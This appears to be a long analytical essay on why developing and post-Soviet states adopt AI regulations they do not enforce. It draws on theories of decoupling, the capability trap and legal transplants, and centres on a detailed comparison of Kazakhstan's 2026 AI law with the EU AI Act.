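An Indian school programme is closer to means–ends decoupling, in which a policy is carried out but does not achieve its aim. A 1996 survey found 48% of teachers absent from rural schools in the states it covered. From 2001 the government spent more on buildings, hiring and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%.

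A public body can justify itself by its results or by its resemblance to successful bodies abroad. Pritchett and colleagues argue that where the surrounding system rewards resemblance, everyone involved has reason to accept this. On this argument, the head of an AI regulator would have to answer personally if a home-made inspection method failed, but could defend a European one as best practice. An official who spent three weeks investigating one suspicious system would fall behind colleagues who completed their files. A foreign donor would have to show progress at the end of the year, and could count training sessions and new policies far more easily than harms avoided.

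Officials, agency heads and donors each lose by changing course alone. A thorough official misses a promotion, a candid agency head loses a grant, and a donor who refused to count documents as progress would have little to report. Pritchett and colleagues call this a capability trap, in which a state keeps reforming but hardly becomes more capable.

They also estimated how slowly states become more effective. On a scale of government effectiveness that runs from 1 for Somalia to 10 for Singapore, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. It had therefore gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and at that rate would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. The estimate for Nigeria ranges from 82 to 400 years, depending on which of three indicators one uses, so these figures are no use as forecasts, but they do show how little decades of reform had achieved.

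The second mechanism in *Looking Like a State* is premature load bearing, in which reformers give a new organisation tasks beyond its ability, and it fails and loses support. Suppose a new AI authority has 12 officials, who work a combined 2,640 days a year. The law requires them to examine 400 high-risk systems, and a proper examination takes 15 days. They can examine 176 systems properly and leave 224 unexamined, or they can spend between six and seven days on each system and report that they have examined all 400. If parliament and the donor ask only for the total, the authority will probably choose the shallow examinations. An authority that started with honest and capable staff can therefore become ceremonial because of its workload.

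Governments usually respond to failure by writing a better policy, training staff, setting up a separate donor-funded project or spending more. Each response seems reasonable but can prolong the failure. Pritchett and colleagues point out that a better policy that requires just as much of the same organisation will fail in the same way a few years later.

They set out to explain how states keep failing rather than why, and their three cases and ratings of state performance cannot prove that donors' rewards cause the failure. They also accept that copying is the right approach to problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines. Copying may also suit some parts of AI oversight. A test for a known security flaw should work as well in Dhaka as in Brussels, but a procedure for stopping an AI system that a minister favours may not.

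### What a published policy earns, and who helps to write it

A government can quickly improve its place in international rankings by publishing a document. In the Global Index, a well-drafted law that nobody applies can earn most of the points for its policy area, and commentators then quote the results. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, the study of Nigeria, compares the country's 96th place in a 2022 index of AI readiness with Rwanda's 79th and Kenya's 71st. A strategy also gives a government something to report to international bodies. The same study notes that UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, asked its members to report by February 2025 on how far they had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics.

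Aid agencies often help to prepare the document as well. UNESCO has used its AI readiness assessment in more than 60 countries, according to *Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026). UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the government jointly organised the launch of Bangladesh's assessment report in November 2025, according to the state news agency BSS (*First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled*, 2025). A draft policy followed two months later. Some aid is aimed at implementation too. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* draws on a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, with French and British aid money, for a toolkit meant to help governments design AI policies and carry them out.

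A policy can also attract investors. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, presented the country's AI policy as part of a plan to become Africa's leading destination for developing and deploying trustworthy AI, as allAfrica reported. European Union membership is a larger incentive. Candidates such as Moldova and Ukraine have to bring their laws into line with EU law, which now includes the AI Act. EU officials also examine enforcement, but that is harder to check from abroad than the text of a law.

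Any government that adopts AI rules on paper gets these rewards, whether or not it intends to carry them out. A government can therefore benefit from insincere adoption, but this does not prove that any particular government was insincere.

Foreign involvement in drafting does not settle why governments adopt AI rules they do not carry out, either. Rwanda's ICT ministry (MINICT) wrote its AI policy with the national utilities regulator. MINICT's *Artificial Intelligence Background* credits support from FAIR Forward (a programme of the German development agency GIZ), a technology policy centre in Kigali and The Future Society, an international non-profit. According to SOAS, University of London, one of its doctoral scholars co-drafted Bangladesh's policy with national experts. DigiBangla Tech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026) lists the foreign texts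 the draft refers to, including guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, of which Bangladesh is not a member. Outside experts may well improve a text, but they tend to leave once it is finished, so the people who have to apply a clause are not the ones who know why it is there.

Google's reported role in Nigeria's 2025 strategy raises a different worry. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) says that a Google report recommending "cloud-first" adoption guided the strategy and, citing the journal Just Security, that Google committed $2.1 million to its development. If this account is right, Google had a clear conflict of interest because it sells cloud services, but the account doesn't show which passages the company influenced. Such influence also wouldn't be a case of decoupling, because a company that helps write a permissive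 strategy has no reason to fear that officials will carry it out.

### The five policies today

Bangladesh's draft policy for 2026–2030 is the most ambitious of the five. Hasan's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* reports that it would ban social scoring and indiscriminate biometric surveillance, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, and hold those who deploy them liable regardless of intent. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, count seven proposed regulatory bodies. They expect the new data authority to open with about a dozen officials from the government's technology division, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. That would almost by definition be premature load bearing, which means giving an organisation tasks before it can carry them out. Wasif views the design more favourably. It leaves much of the supervision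 to existing ministries, as the World Bank advises for states with little regulatory capacity. But Wasif also found that the coordinating agency was not yet operating and that nobody had drafted the Act of Parliament needed for the independent oversight committee.

The policy still seems to be a draft. *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election* (DigiBangla Tech, 2025) reported that a senior official promised in December 2025 to finalize it before the coming election. In early February, *Bangladesh pledges maiden AI policy at DCO General Assembly in Kuwait* (Hossain, 2026) described a pledge to an international assembly that the policy would appear that month. *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (BSS, 2026) reported that in July a minister of the newly elected government told a meeting in Shanghai that Bangladesh was making rapid progress on the policy. Bangladesh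 has presented the policy to two foreign audiences but has not adopted it, so this is not a failure of enforcement.

Bangladesh's earlier strategy, from 2019–2020, is a better example of the gap between adopting a policy and carrying it out. Wasif writes that almost none of its roadmaps materialised, partly because of political upheaval but more because the strategy didn't commit any institution to anything. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) more mildly calls implementation slow.

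Rwanda's Cabinet approved an AI policy in April 2023, at a cost of $76.5 million over five years. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported then that at least $1.2 million was available or budgeted, less than 2% of the total. Chowdhury and Das use this figure to show that the policy lacks money, but it dates from the policy's first weeks, when most five-year plans still need funding. The Gates Foundation later committed $7.5 million to a Rwandan AI hub, and The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* reports that the hub's funding has since more than doubled. The hub exists to develop and deploy AI tools, so its budget is poor evidence of what Rwanda or its donors spend on checking them.

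According to the OECD, the policy also recommended a Responsible AI Office within its first year. Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026 that this office had not yet opened. But a ministry official had told The New Times in June 2024 that the ministry had established an AI office, and iAfrica reported in June 2026 that a new National AI Agency would take over the office's responsibilities. An office of some kind probably existed, although none of these reports mentions a decision it made.

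Rwanda's new AI agency is to handle governance, ethics, deployment, research, skills, industry growth and international partnerships. That is a lot of work for an agency whose structure and timetable the government had not published when the Cabinet approved it, according to KT Press' *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026). The same agency would also be responsible for both promoting and restraining AI.

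The evidence on Ghana and Indonesia comes from a few lines in Chowdhury and Das's article. Ghana launched a strategy in October 2023, but its Cabinet did not approve it until February 2026. The Responsible AI Office promised in the strategy did not exist two months after the approval, but the gap of more than two years between launch and approval is stronger evidence than such a short delay. Indonesia published its strategy in 2020, and by April 2026 it had still not created the AI ethics council that the strategy called for. Meanwhile, it introduced facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework. A council of experts costs far less than a facial recognition system, so lack of money is a weak explanation for why Indonesia has only the system.

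Nigeria's strategy imposes no binding duties and sets no compliance deadlines, according to a Chatham House analysis that the Nigerian study cites. The study provides more evidence about expectations than about events. Its 27 "interviews" were answers to an online form. One of the researchers posted the form between February and June 2024 to a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had joined the bar between 2005 and 2007, and about 7% replied. Seven more lawyers, from finance, insurance and large companies, joined a group discussion in December 2024.

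Many of the corporate lawyers interviewed doubted that regulators understood AI well enough to control it. One worked for a multinational that used its parent company's AI policy without adapting it to Nigeria, and another for a financial technology firm that relied heavily on AI but had no formal policy. Companies, like states, evidently import rules or do without them. But the study included no interviews with regulators and no documented case of an agency ignoring an AI rule. Its conclusion that agencies may lack will, resources or knowledge is a plausible interpretation of the lawyers' views. The study also mentions that Nigeria's data protection authority fined a large bank in 2024, so Nigerian regulators can act in at least one field.

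### Poverty, dependence or pretence

In their forewords to the Global Index, Robert Opp blames shortages for governments' failure to carry out AI rules, and Vilas Dhar blames the weak bargaining power of states that depend on foreign technology. Neither explanation means that governments were pretending when they adopted the rules. Opp adds that ministries acquire AI piecemeal, through software purchases and suppliers' platforms, so a government may lose track of what it is using.

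Both accounts are credible, and a critic who calls every unfunded policy a sham will often be wrong. But Dhar's account explains why poorer states choose non-binding rules, not why they leave binding ones unenforced. Dhar's examples also show that weaker states have some room to act, since Peru has passed a comprehensive binding AI law and Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise.

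The explanations predict different behaviour, and an observer can look for it.

| What to compare | If means or bargaining power are lacking | If the rule is for show |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and expensive duties | The government carries out the cheap ones first | It neglects cheap duties too, if they would expose it |
| Foreign companies and its own ministries | Where dependence is the problem, it is firmer with its ministries | It is at least as lenient with its ministries |
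| AI rules and other digital laws | It struggles with all of them | It enforces those that serve its interests |
| Requests for relief | It asks for fewer duties or more time | It is content with ambitious duties that nobody checks |

The limited evidence doesn't favour a purely material explanation. A government can publish a list of the AI systems it knows its ministries use without a laboratory or a foreign company's consent. Yet this is the least common policy in the Global Index. Opp's point about scattered purchases explains incomplete lists better than it explains the absence of any duty to publish one.

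In Bangladesh, too, the state could apply a digital law when its leaders wanted to. Wasif recalls that the previous government used the Digital Security Act widely to arrest journalists and silence opponents, though arresting a journalist takes different skills from auditing an algorithm. The interim government that followed wrote the AI draft and invited public comments on it, which takes little effort. Its wider digital reforms were less open. In its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, the Global Network Initiative regretted a missed chance for a transparent, consultative process.

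Chowdhury and Das insist that the gap between adopting rules and carrying them out is structural and not a matter of political will. Their observations about seconded officials and databases that can't exchange data show that lack of capacity is a large part of the reason in Bangladesh, but don't rule out a lack of will.

### Does an empty rule do good or harm?

The best evidence on this question comes from research on human rights. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, compared governments' ratification of human rights treaties with their records of repression from 1976 to 1999. Ratification was not associated with better treatment of citizens, and was sometimes associated with worse. But countries whose citizens had more links to international non-governmental organisations tended to improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the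 paradox of empty promises. Governments signed for appearances, but this helped establish a standard that activists could hold them to.

Later work has qualified both halves of the paradox. Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors have become stricter, which makes recent governments look worse than earlier ones that behaved the same way. After correcting for this, Fariss found that ratification was generally associated with better practice. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people had both a reason to invoke a treaty and some chance of success. In a 2007 follow-up article, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found hardly any effect on the most repressive governments, even many years after ratification.

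If AI rules work the same way, a neglected law could still be useful wherever somebody independent can invoke it. A related example is Kenya's biometric identity scheme, Huduma Namba. The government introduced it before the country had strong data protection law, and the High Court suspended it over violations of privacy rights. The written right mattered because people were willing to sue and a court was willing to rule against the state.

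Critics, by contrast, argue that empty rules protect the abuses they describe. Chowdhury and Das argue that an unenforceable framework leads citizens to believe they have protection when they have none, and investors to believe that a regulator is at work. McGill University's *Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh* warns that governments can easily use the language of ethical AI to gain credibility. Dhar fears that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, "recognition begins to stand in for remedy" and the pressure to act on the commitment fades.

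The idea that empty rules crowd out real reform is harder to test, because that requires knowing what a government would have done without them. Premature load bearing suggests one way it could happen. When an authority fails in public, it becomes harder to win support for the next one, and the few trained staff will have spent their time on reports.

Whether people can use a rule that the government ignores depends largely on the kind of document it appears in. Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code gives people a right of appeal, so even if officials ignore the code for years, a claimant with a lawyer can try to use it. Nigeria's strategy isn't binding, so an activist can quote it only to embarrass a minister. Bangladesh's draft policy promises human review and a way to contest automated decisions, but someone who loses a benefit because of an algorithm can't enforce a draft in court.

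## What happens to a foreign AI law when a state imports it?

Legal scholars call a law that one country adopts from another a legal transplant, and they have argued since the 1970s about whether such laws still work in the new country. This matters for AI oversight because many governments consulted the European Union's AI Act when writing their own AI rules. Kazakhstan's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 18 January 2026, is a useful post-Soviet case. Its drafters borrowed the EU's idea of risk classes and several of its prohibitions, and officials have had most of a year to apply them.

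### Do laws travel?

In *Legal Transplants* (1974), the legal historian Alan Watson argued that law changes mainly through borrowing, and that rules can move easily between societies with little in common. Roman private law outlived the slave-owning society that made it and shaped the civil codes of modern Europe. Lawyers do most of the borrowing, and they would rather adopt a respected rule than invent one. If Watson is right, Kazakhstan can use an article from an EU law without first becoming more like an EU country.

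Pierre Legrand argued in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997) that a state can import the words of a foreign rule but not the rule itself. In his view, a rule also includes the meaning that judges, officials and citizens give its words, and that meaning comes from their own legal culture. Lawyers in the importing country therefore read the words in their own way and end up with a different rule.

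Watson and Legrand disagree less than it seems, because Watson was mainly tracing where rules came from and accepted that a borrowed rule may work differently in the country that adopts it. Oversight depends on how officials apply the rule. The decree in the invented welfare office could match a French one word for word, and the only result could still be officials signing what they haven't read. But Legrand's claim that legal transplants are impossible makes it hard to explain why some imported laws work much better than others.

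Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard looked for that explanation in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003). They compared 49 countries, using existing ratings of courts, corruption, the rule of law and the risk that a government would seize property or break contracts. Some countries had developed their own law. Others had imported it but adapted it to local conditions, or had people who already knew its basic principles. The rest had imported it without either advantage, and their legal institutions worked less well. How a country received its law mattered more than whether that law was English, French, German or Scandinavian. Japan is a standard example of adaptation. It postponed a French-inspired civil code in 1892 and, after years of argument among Japanese lawyers, adopted one that owed more to German models.

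The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which countries had adapted their law. Many of the countries that had not adapted it were former colonies, so conquest may explain part of the difference. The sample also contained no post-communist states, but *Law and Finance in Transition Economies* (2000), by Pistor, Martin Raiser and Stanislaw Gelfer, covered 24 of them. These states had greatly improved their laws on shareholders and creditors, often with foreign help, but the effectiveness of their legal institutions had a much stronger influence than those laws on whether firms could raise outside money. Both studies concern commercial law, not AI.

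In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya describes how countries adapt foreign norms, a process he calls localisation. Local officials and experts present a foreign norm as compatible with their country's beliefs and practices, remove the parts that don't fit, and build the rest into existing practice. In the 1990s, Southeast Asian governments accepted the idea of regional security talks after removing its more intrusive elements. They rejected a Thai proposal that would have let them comment openly on each other's internal affairs, because it clashed with their principle of non-interference.

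Acharya wanted to show that local actors are more than passive recipients, and did not regard localisation as a defect. Localisation can make a foreign rule workable, but it can also remove safeguards that would have inconvenienced the people adapting it. To tell which has happened in Kazakhstan, we need to know what its officials were already doing with AI when parliament took up the law.

### What Kazakhstan had before the law

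Kazakh police were using facial recognition well before 2026. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* (2026), an Oxford survey of AI in the country's criminal justice, describes a platform called Safe City, which the interior ministry operates in cooperation with the National Security Committee and the digital ministry. Kazakhstan had about 1.4 million surveillance cameras in late 2024, at least 19,000 of them with AI functions. The software recognises faces and vehicles, detects unattended objects and analyses behaviour in public places. Police in control centres receive the data in real time. The system reportedly led to the detention of more than 500 wanted people in the year to June 2025, but that figure comes without a count of the people the software misidentified.

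In June 2025 the lower house of Kazakhstan's parliament approved a ban on clothing that hides the face in public (The Times of Central Asia, *Kazakhstan Moves to Ban Face-Coverings in Public*, 2025). Euronews (2025) quotes the text as forbidding "clothing items in public places that impede facial recognition". It allows exceptions for work, medicine, bad weather, sport and cultural events, but not for religion. The Blavatnik School of Government sees the ban as a way to make Safe City work better, while many people in Kazakhstan understood it as aimed at the niqab and the burqa. Both may be true, and in either case the law places a duty on the people being filmed but none on the police who use the cameras.

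The police had other AI tools. A Senate committee heard in May 2025 that the interior ministry used "predictive analytics". A digital assistant introduced that June analyses witnesses' speech and behaviour for signs of inconsistency. Data protection law barely restricted the use of these tools. It lets the police and courts process personal data without consent in their cases, and it does not apply to intelligence work or to what Kazakh law calls operational and search activity.

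Parliament adopted the AI law in November 2025. If the drafters had copied the EU's entire list of prohibited uses, they would have had to outlaw some of what these bodies were doing or make them seek permission for it.

### The law beside its model

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has 31 articles, against 113 in the EU Act. The following table compares their main provisions.

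| Matter | EU AI Act | Kazakhstan's law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect health, safety and rights, and support innovation | Develop AI and encourage its use | Replaced |
| Main bearer of duties | The provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market | The owner or possessor; the law does not define a developer | Replaced |
| High-risk class | Lawmakers list the uses, such as policing and welfare | The owner classifies the system by what would happen if it failed | Softened |
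| Manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people | Ban | Ban | Copied |
| Social scoring | Ban where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Ban, except where laws provide otherwise | Softened |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban on inferring race, politics, religion and similar traits | Ban only where the purpose is discrimination | Softened |
| Recognising emotions | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | Ban without consent, except where laws provide otherwise | Wider in scope, easier to avoid |
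| Predicting crime from profiling alone | Ban | No ban | Dropped |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Ban, with narrow exceptions that need authorisation | No ban | Dropped |
| Checks on high-risk systems | Every system, though developers may do most checks themselves | Audit if the owner applies for a trusted list | Softened |
| Public listing | Compulsory register for most listed high-risk uses | Voluntary list of trusted systems | Replaced |
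| Impact assessment by public bodies | Compulsory for most high-risk uses | None | Dropped |
| Explanation of decisions | For people affected by high-risk systems | For users, as the user agreement and other laws provide | Softened |
| Supervisor | Must act independently | A government ministry | Softened |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties for their developers | None | Dropped |
| State AI platform, levels of autonomy, ban on illegal output | No equivalent | Included | Added |

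The ban on social scoring is clearly borrowed. Both texts forbid classifying people over time by their social behaviour or by known, presumed or predicted characteristics, but the Kazakh text allows exceptions under other laws. *Bridging the Gap*, a comparison of the two texts by legal scholars, objects to these exceptions, arguing that a prohibition should apply directly, without later rules that can weaken it.

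The exception may also have had a practical purpose. The EU forbids scoring only if it leads to unfair treatment, and the Kazakh drafters left that condition out. Read literally, their ban would cover almost any sorting of citizens by a computer, including the state's Digital Family Card, which combines official databases to group families by how much help they need, so the law had to include some exception. Keeping the EU's condition would have solved this problem without letting future laws decide what counts as acceptable scoring.

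The two omissions in policing are harder to attribute to drafting. *Bridging the Gap* argues that parliament deliberately left out the ban on crime prediction because lawmakers considered AI acceptable in law enforcement. The article cites no record of their discussions, but the omissions match the systems the police already had. The article also overstates the contrast with the EU, which it says comprehensively bans mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing. The EU lets police use live facial recognition to find missing people, locate suspects in serious crimes and prevent attacks, so some of what Safe City does could be legal there. European police would need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, which Kazakhstan's law does not require.

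Kazakhstan's AI law adds a ban on using AI to create or distribute anything that Kazakh law prohibits. The EU Act has no such general clause. The ban ties AI regulation to the state's existing controls on information, which is close to what Acharya means by grafting. The law also sets up a national AI platform and requires public bodies, except the security services, to give it access to their data.

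### Who decides what counts as high-risk

Kazakhstan classifies an AI system as high-risk if disrupting or stopping it could cause an emergency or serious harm to security, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. This definition suits a power grid better than the invented welfare office, where payments would continue if the algorithm stopped. The harm there occurs when the algorithm runs normally and wrongly flags 200 people. An official could argue that wrong results are a kind of disruption, but the EU avoids the question by listing systems that assess eligibility for welfare as high-risk.

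The owner then decides which class applies, following general rules for classifying information technology. In the EU, too, a developer can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, but the developer starts from a list written by others.

It is also unclear who is responsible for an AI system. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) point out in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that the law does not define developers, distributors or the companies that install AI systems for others. The two lawyers expect it to be hard to divide responsibility between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, a local installer and the Kazakh owner. Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva, a former member of parliament who helped draft the law, gave a simpler answer in *ИИ* ("AI"), a Kazakh newspaper article by Шпаков (2026). Smyshlyaeva regards AI as an auxiliary tool, so whoever has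 to take a decision is responsible for it. Vyacheslav Kats, a network security expert quoted in the same article, said that parties could settle liability by contract but avoid the subject because none of them wants to be liable.

Commentators describe the audit duty differently. Шпаков writes that high-risk systems need an audit but that the law doesn't provide for compulsory independent checks like those in finance. Khamidullina and Greshnikov say that an audit is compulsory for high-risk systems that form part of critical infrastructure. The AI law itself requires an audit only from owners who want their systems on a list of trusted systems, which the government agency for each sector compiles. The duty for critical infrastructure probably comes from information security law, because the AI law treats such systems as state systems for information security purposes. Any other owner can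 avoid an audit by not applying for the list. Owners who do apply arrange the audit themselves, which creates the usual risk that an auditor will try to please a paying client.

Trusted lists could help a hospital or bank choose a supplier. But they do not show which high-risk systems exist, and the owner of a doubtful system has good reason to stay off them.

### Rights that depend on the small print

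Kazakhstan's law entitles users to an explanation of results that affect their rights, "in the manner prescribed by the user agreement" and by other legislation. The AI system's owner sets the conditions of use, so the company or ministry that owes the explanation can influence how much it has to explain. Users may also refuse to deal with an AI system unless another law requires them to.

Another problem is that the law gives these rights to users, defined as people who use the system to perform a task. In the welfare office, that means the official, not the claimant. Another article mentions users "in relation to whom decisions are made", so a court could extend the rights to claimants. The EU avoids this uncertainty by giving the right to any affected person.

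Kazakhstan's Digital Code, in force since July 2026, helps fill the gap. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, people subject to a fully automated decision can now find out that an algorithm was involved, get an explanation of the main factors and ask for human review. A decision is fully automated only if no human took part in assessing the circumstances or confirming the result. A ministry could argue that its welfare officials confirm every result by signing the forms. A claimant might then lose the right to human review even if the official signed without reading the form.

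The AI law doesn't require a proper check by a human either. It divides systems into three levels of autonomy, and the highest covers those whose decisions nobody can correct or cancel. The law leaves the rules for such systems to other legislation. Smyshlyaeva gives drones as an example, since aviation and transport laws already have provisions for them.

### A ministry that promotes, builds and supervises

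The EU requires national supervisors to act independently and without bias. In Kazakhstan, the supervisor is the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, created in September 2025. It also makes AI policy, writes the detailed rules and manages state infrastructure, including the national platform. Its predecessor helped run Safe City, so an inspector who found a serious fault in that system would be reporting on their own superiors' project.

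Buribayeva, Khamzina and Buribayev (2026), in *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan’s public sector*, also start from the premise that the hidden risks of government AI come less from the technical performance of systems than from the legal rules, institutional design and centralised databases around them. They examined the AI law and several state data projects, including the Digital Family Card, and reanalysed 53 existing interviews with civil servants. Such interviews can reveal unwritten rules. But civil servants may be careful about criticising projects their government promotes, and researchers who reuse old interviews cannot ask new questions.

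### What a breach costs

Parliament added Article 641-1 to the Code of Administrative Offences, which covers minor offences. According to the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025), the article contains two offences. Owners can be liable if they fail to tell users that content is synthetic and the omission may mislead them. They can also be liable if they fail to manage the risks of a high-risk system and harm follows, such as damage to health, discrimination or the spread of prohibited or false information.

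Kazakhstan sets fines in monthly calculation indices (MCI), worth 4,325 tenge each in 2026. QazMonitor, a Kazakh news site, lists the fines for a first failure to label AI content, and Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* gives the same figure for individuals. The dollar amounts use The Times of Central Asia's exchange rate of 0.00217 dollars per tenge, as displayed on 29 November 2026.

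| Offender | Units | Tenge | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 | 64,875 | 141 |
| Small business or non-profit organisation | 20 | 86,500 | 188 |
| Medium-sized business | 30 | 129,750 | 282 |
| Large business | 100 | 432,500 | 939 |

The EU's highest fine, for prohibited uses, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. At mid-2026 exchange rates, €35 million was about $40 million, or roughly 280,000 times the fine an individual in Kazakhstan pays for a first offence.

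That ratio compares a ceiling for global companies with a fixed charge for one person. It is fairer to compare the fines for large companies that fail to label AI content. The EU's ceiling for them is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to *За зображення, згенеровані ШІ, є ризик отримати штраф від ЄС* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. €15 million is about $17 million, or 18,000 times the Kazakh fine. Kazakhstan is a poorer country with smaller companies, but this explains only a little of the difference. Khamidullina and Greshnikov tell business readers that the fines are not significant for medium-sized and large firms, and that damage to their reputation may cost them more.

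A large company would worry more about having its AI system stopped than about a fine. ismet.kz reports that a second breach within a year brings a higher fine and, in certain cases, a suspension or complete ban of the system. But these penalties apply only if a regulator has recorded the first breach.

The gaps in the offences matter more than the size of the fines. Neither offence punishes the use of a prohibited system as such, although the EU sets its heaviest fines for this. An owner who skips the risk management commits an offence under Article 641-1 only if the system is high-risk and somebody is harmed. Owners classify their own systems, so choosing a lower class also gives them a defence against the fine. QazMonitor's list of possible offenders doesn't include ministries or the police. The EU isn't uniformly strict about public bodies either, because each member state decides how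 far its own can be fined.

### The first year of enforcement

By early December 2026, nearly eleven months after the law took effect, no case under Article 641-1 seems to have been reported in English or Russian. There may have been unreported cases, since a journalist may ignore a $141 fine. But a first penalty under the country's new AI law would probably have been news, and the ministry would have had good reason to announce it. Khamidullina and Greshnikov wrote in June that court practice on AI was undeveloped, while practice on personal data breaches was well developed and courts frequently held companies liable for them. As of July, the Blavatnik School of Government had found no published criminal case in which a court ruled on whether investigators, prosecutors or judges had used AI lawfully.

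Other rules on digital life produced many cases. By 23 June 2026, less than a year after the ban on hiding the face took effect, police had penalised 1,613 people under it, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Более 1600 казахстанцев наказали за сокрытие лица в общественных местах* (2026). A first breach brings a warning, and a second within a year brings a fine of 10 MCI, or about $94. Orda.kz's *Astana Fines 21 Women For Wearing Niqabs In Public* describes police raids in parks, streets and shopping centres in the capital. Despite the headline, at least some of the women may have received only a warning, because they were cited under the first part of the legal article.

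In the first five months of 2026 the state also penalised 59 people for spreading false information and opened 20 criminal cases, according to official figures reported in Караван's *МВД* (2026). A presidential centre against disinformation said that people are liable whether or not they used AI. In October the interior minister told members of parliament that 86 people had been penalised for unlawful content on social media, according to JasAlash.kz's *Қазақстанда әлеуметтік желідегі заңсыз контент үшін 86 адам әкімшілік жауапқа тартылды* (2026).

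These figures show that the state can detect and punish breaches of its rules on face coverings and online speech, but not that it could audit a bank's credit model as easily. Any police officer can see a veil, whereas assessing risk management takes specialists. Temirlan Ziyatov, who chairs an AI industry association, says Kazakhstan is short of people trained in both AI and law, and has warned that the new digital rules might exist "on paper" without practical tools to support them. A new law usually needs detailed rules and trained staff before its first case, so ten months without a reported case is not unusual.

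A lack of specialists is a less convincing explanation for the absence of labelling cases, because someone who can find a false video can usually also see whether it has a warning on it. The police may see no need for a new law because they already have one against false information, in which case the AI law adds little to what they would have done anyway. They may also care more about what a video claims than about whether its maker labelled it. Nobody can tell from the figures which explanation is right, or whether officials spare well-connected owners, because there is no list of unlabelled videos and who made them.

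Notes in the official Russian version show that parliament has since amended the definition of an AI system and the ministry's power to set criteria for recognising one, through an act of 24 June 2026. The amendments may only align the law with the Digital Code. But owners had only five months to learn the original definition, which determines whether the law applies to them.

### Kyrgyzstan and Ukraine

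Kyrgyzstan and Ukraine imported the same ideas in different ways. Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code leaves much of the detail of its AI rules to self-regulatory bodies, which are associations that set standards for their own members.

Self-regulation reduces the danger of premature load bearing, because a poor state doesn't have to hire inspectors it can't afford. It also leaves technical rules to people who understand the technology. It works if expelled members would lose something valuable, such as customers or the right to bid for contracts. In a small market, though, the few companies that supply AI to the government may dominate the association meant to discipline them. An association of companies also can't do much about a police force that misuses a system it has bought. In that case, Kyrgyz citizens depend on the code's right of appeal and on judges who are willing to uphold it.

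Ukraine decided to delay a binding AI law. In a 2023 roadmap and a 2024 white paper, its digital ministry proposed starting with voluntary measures, such as a testing programme for new products, a method for assessing effects on human rights, labelling advice and codes of conduct. A law modelled on the EU Act would follow. More than a dozen technology companies signed a voluntary code in December 2024. The plan excluded military AI, an important exclusion for a country at war.

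Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard found that imported law worked better where people already knew its principles, which gives some support to Ukraine's approach. Companies that have spent two years assessing their systems voluntarily should understand a legal duty to do so. But the companies most likely to sign a code are those with the least to hide, so the others may learn little from the voluntary stage. Governments can also extend that stage indefinitely. Ukraine has less room to do this than Kyrgyzstan or Kazakhstan, because its membership talks with the EU require it to adopt the binding rules eventually.

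### When the copy takes effect before the original

Kazakhstan has required owners of high-risk AI systems to manage the systems' risks since January 2026. The EU has postponed its own high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so Kazakhstan's version took effect more than 22 months before the original. Kazakhstan's labelling duty also took effect before the EU's, which began on 2 August 2026, as reported in Казахстанская правда's *В Евросоюзе ввели обязательную маркировку ИИ-контента* (2026). The EU was first only with its prohibitions, most of which have applied since February 2025.

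This is an unusual legal transplant because no practice has yet developed around the EU's high-risk duties. The borrowers Watson described took over rules that had served another society for generations, and Legrand feared that a borrowed rule would lose the practice that gives it meaning. A Kazakh official who wants to know how much risk management is enough cannot look up a German decision or a French fine. The European technical standards that should answer the question were late, which was one of the main reasons for the postponement.

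An importing state could use the EU's postponement to test the duties first and change those that don't work. The postponement also gives a less willing government an excuse, because it can point out that even Brussels was not ready. Ukraine can continue its voluntary stage until the end of 2027 without falling behind the EU on high-risk systems.

The postponement also limits what the lack of Kazakh cases can prove. For now, Kazakhstan's record can be fairly compared with Europe's only on labelling and on the prohibitions both have adopted.

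## Why are rules enforced against some and not others?

Officials may leave a rule unenforced because they have no inspectors or because nobody has asked them to act. In many post-Soviet states, they also decide whether to enforce a rule based on who broke it. The most detailed research on how they choose comes from Russia and covers taxes, courts and business, not AI. But an AI regulator in the region will recruit from the same civil service and send its cases to the same courts.

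### Punishment held in reserve

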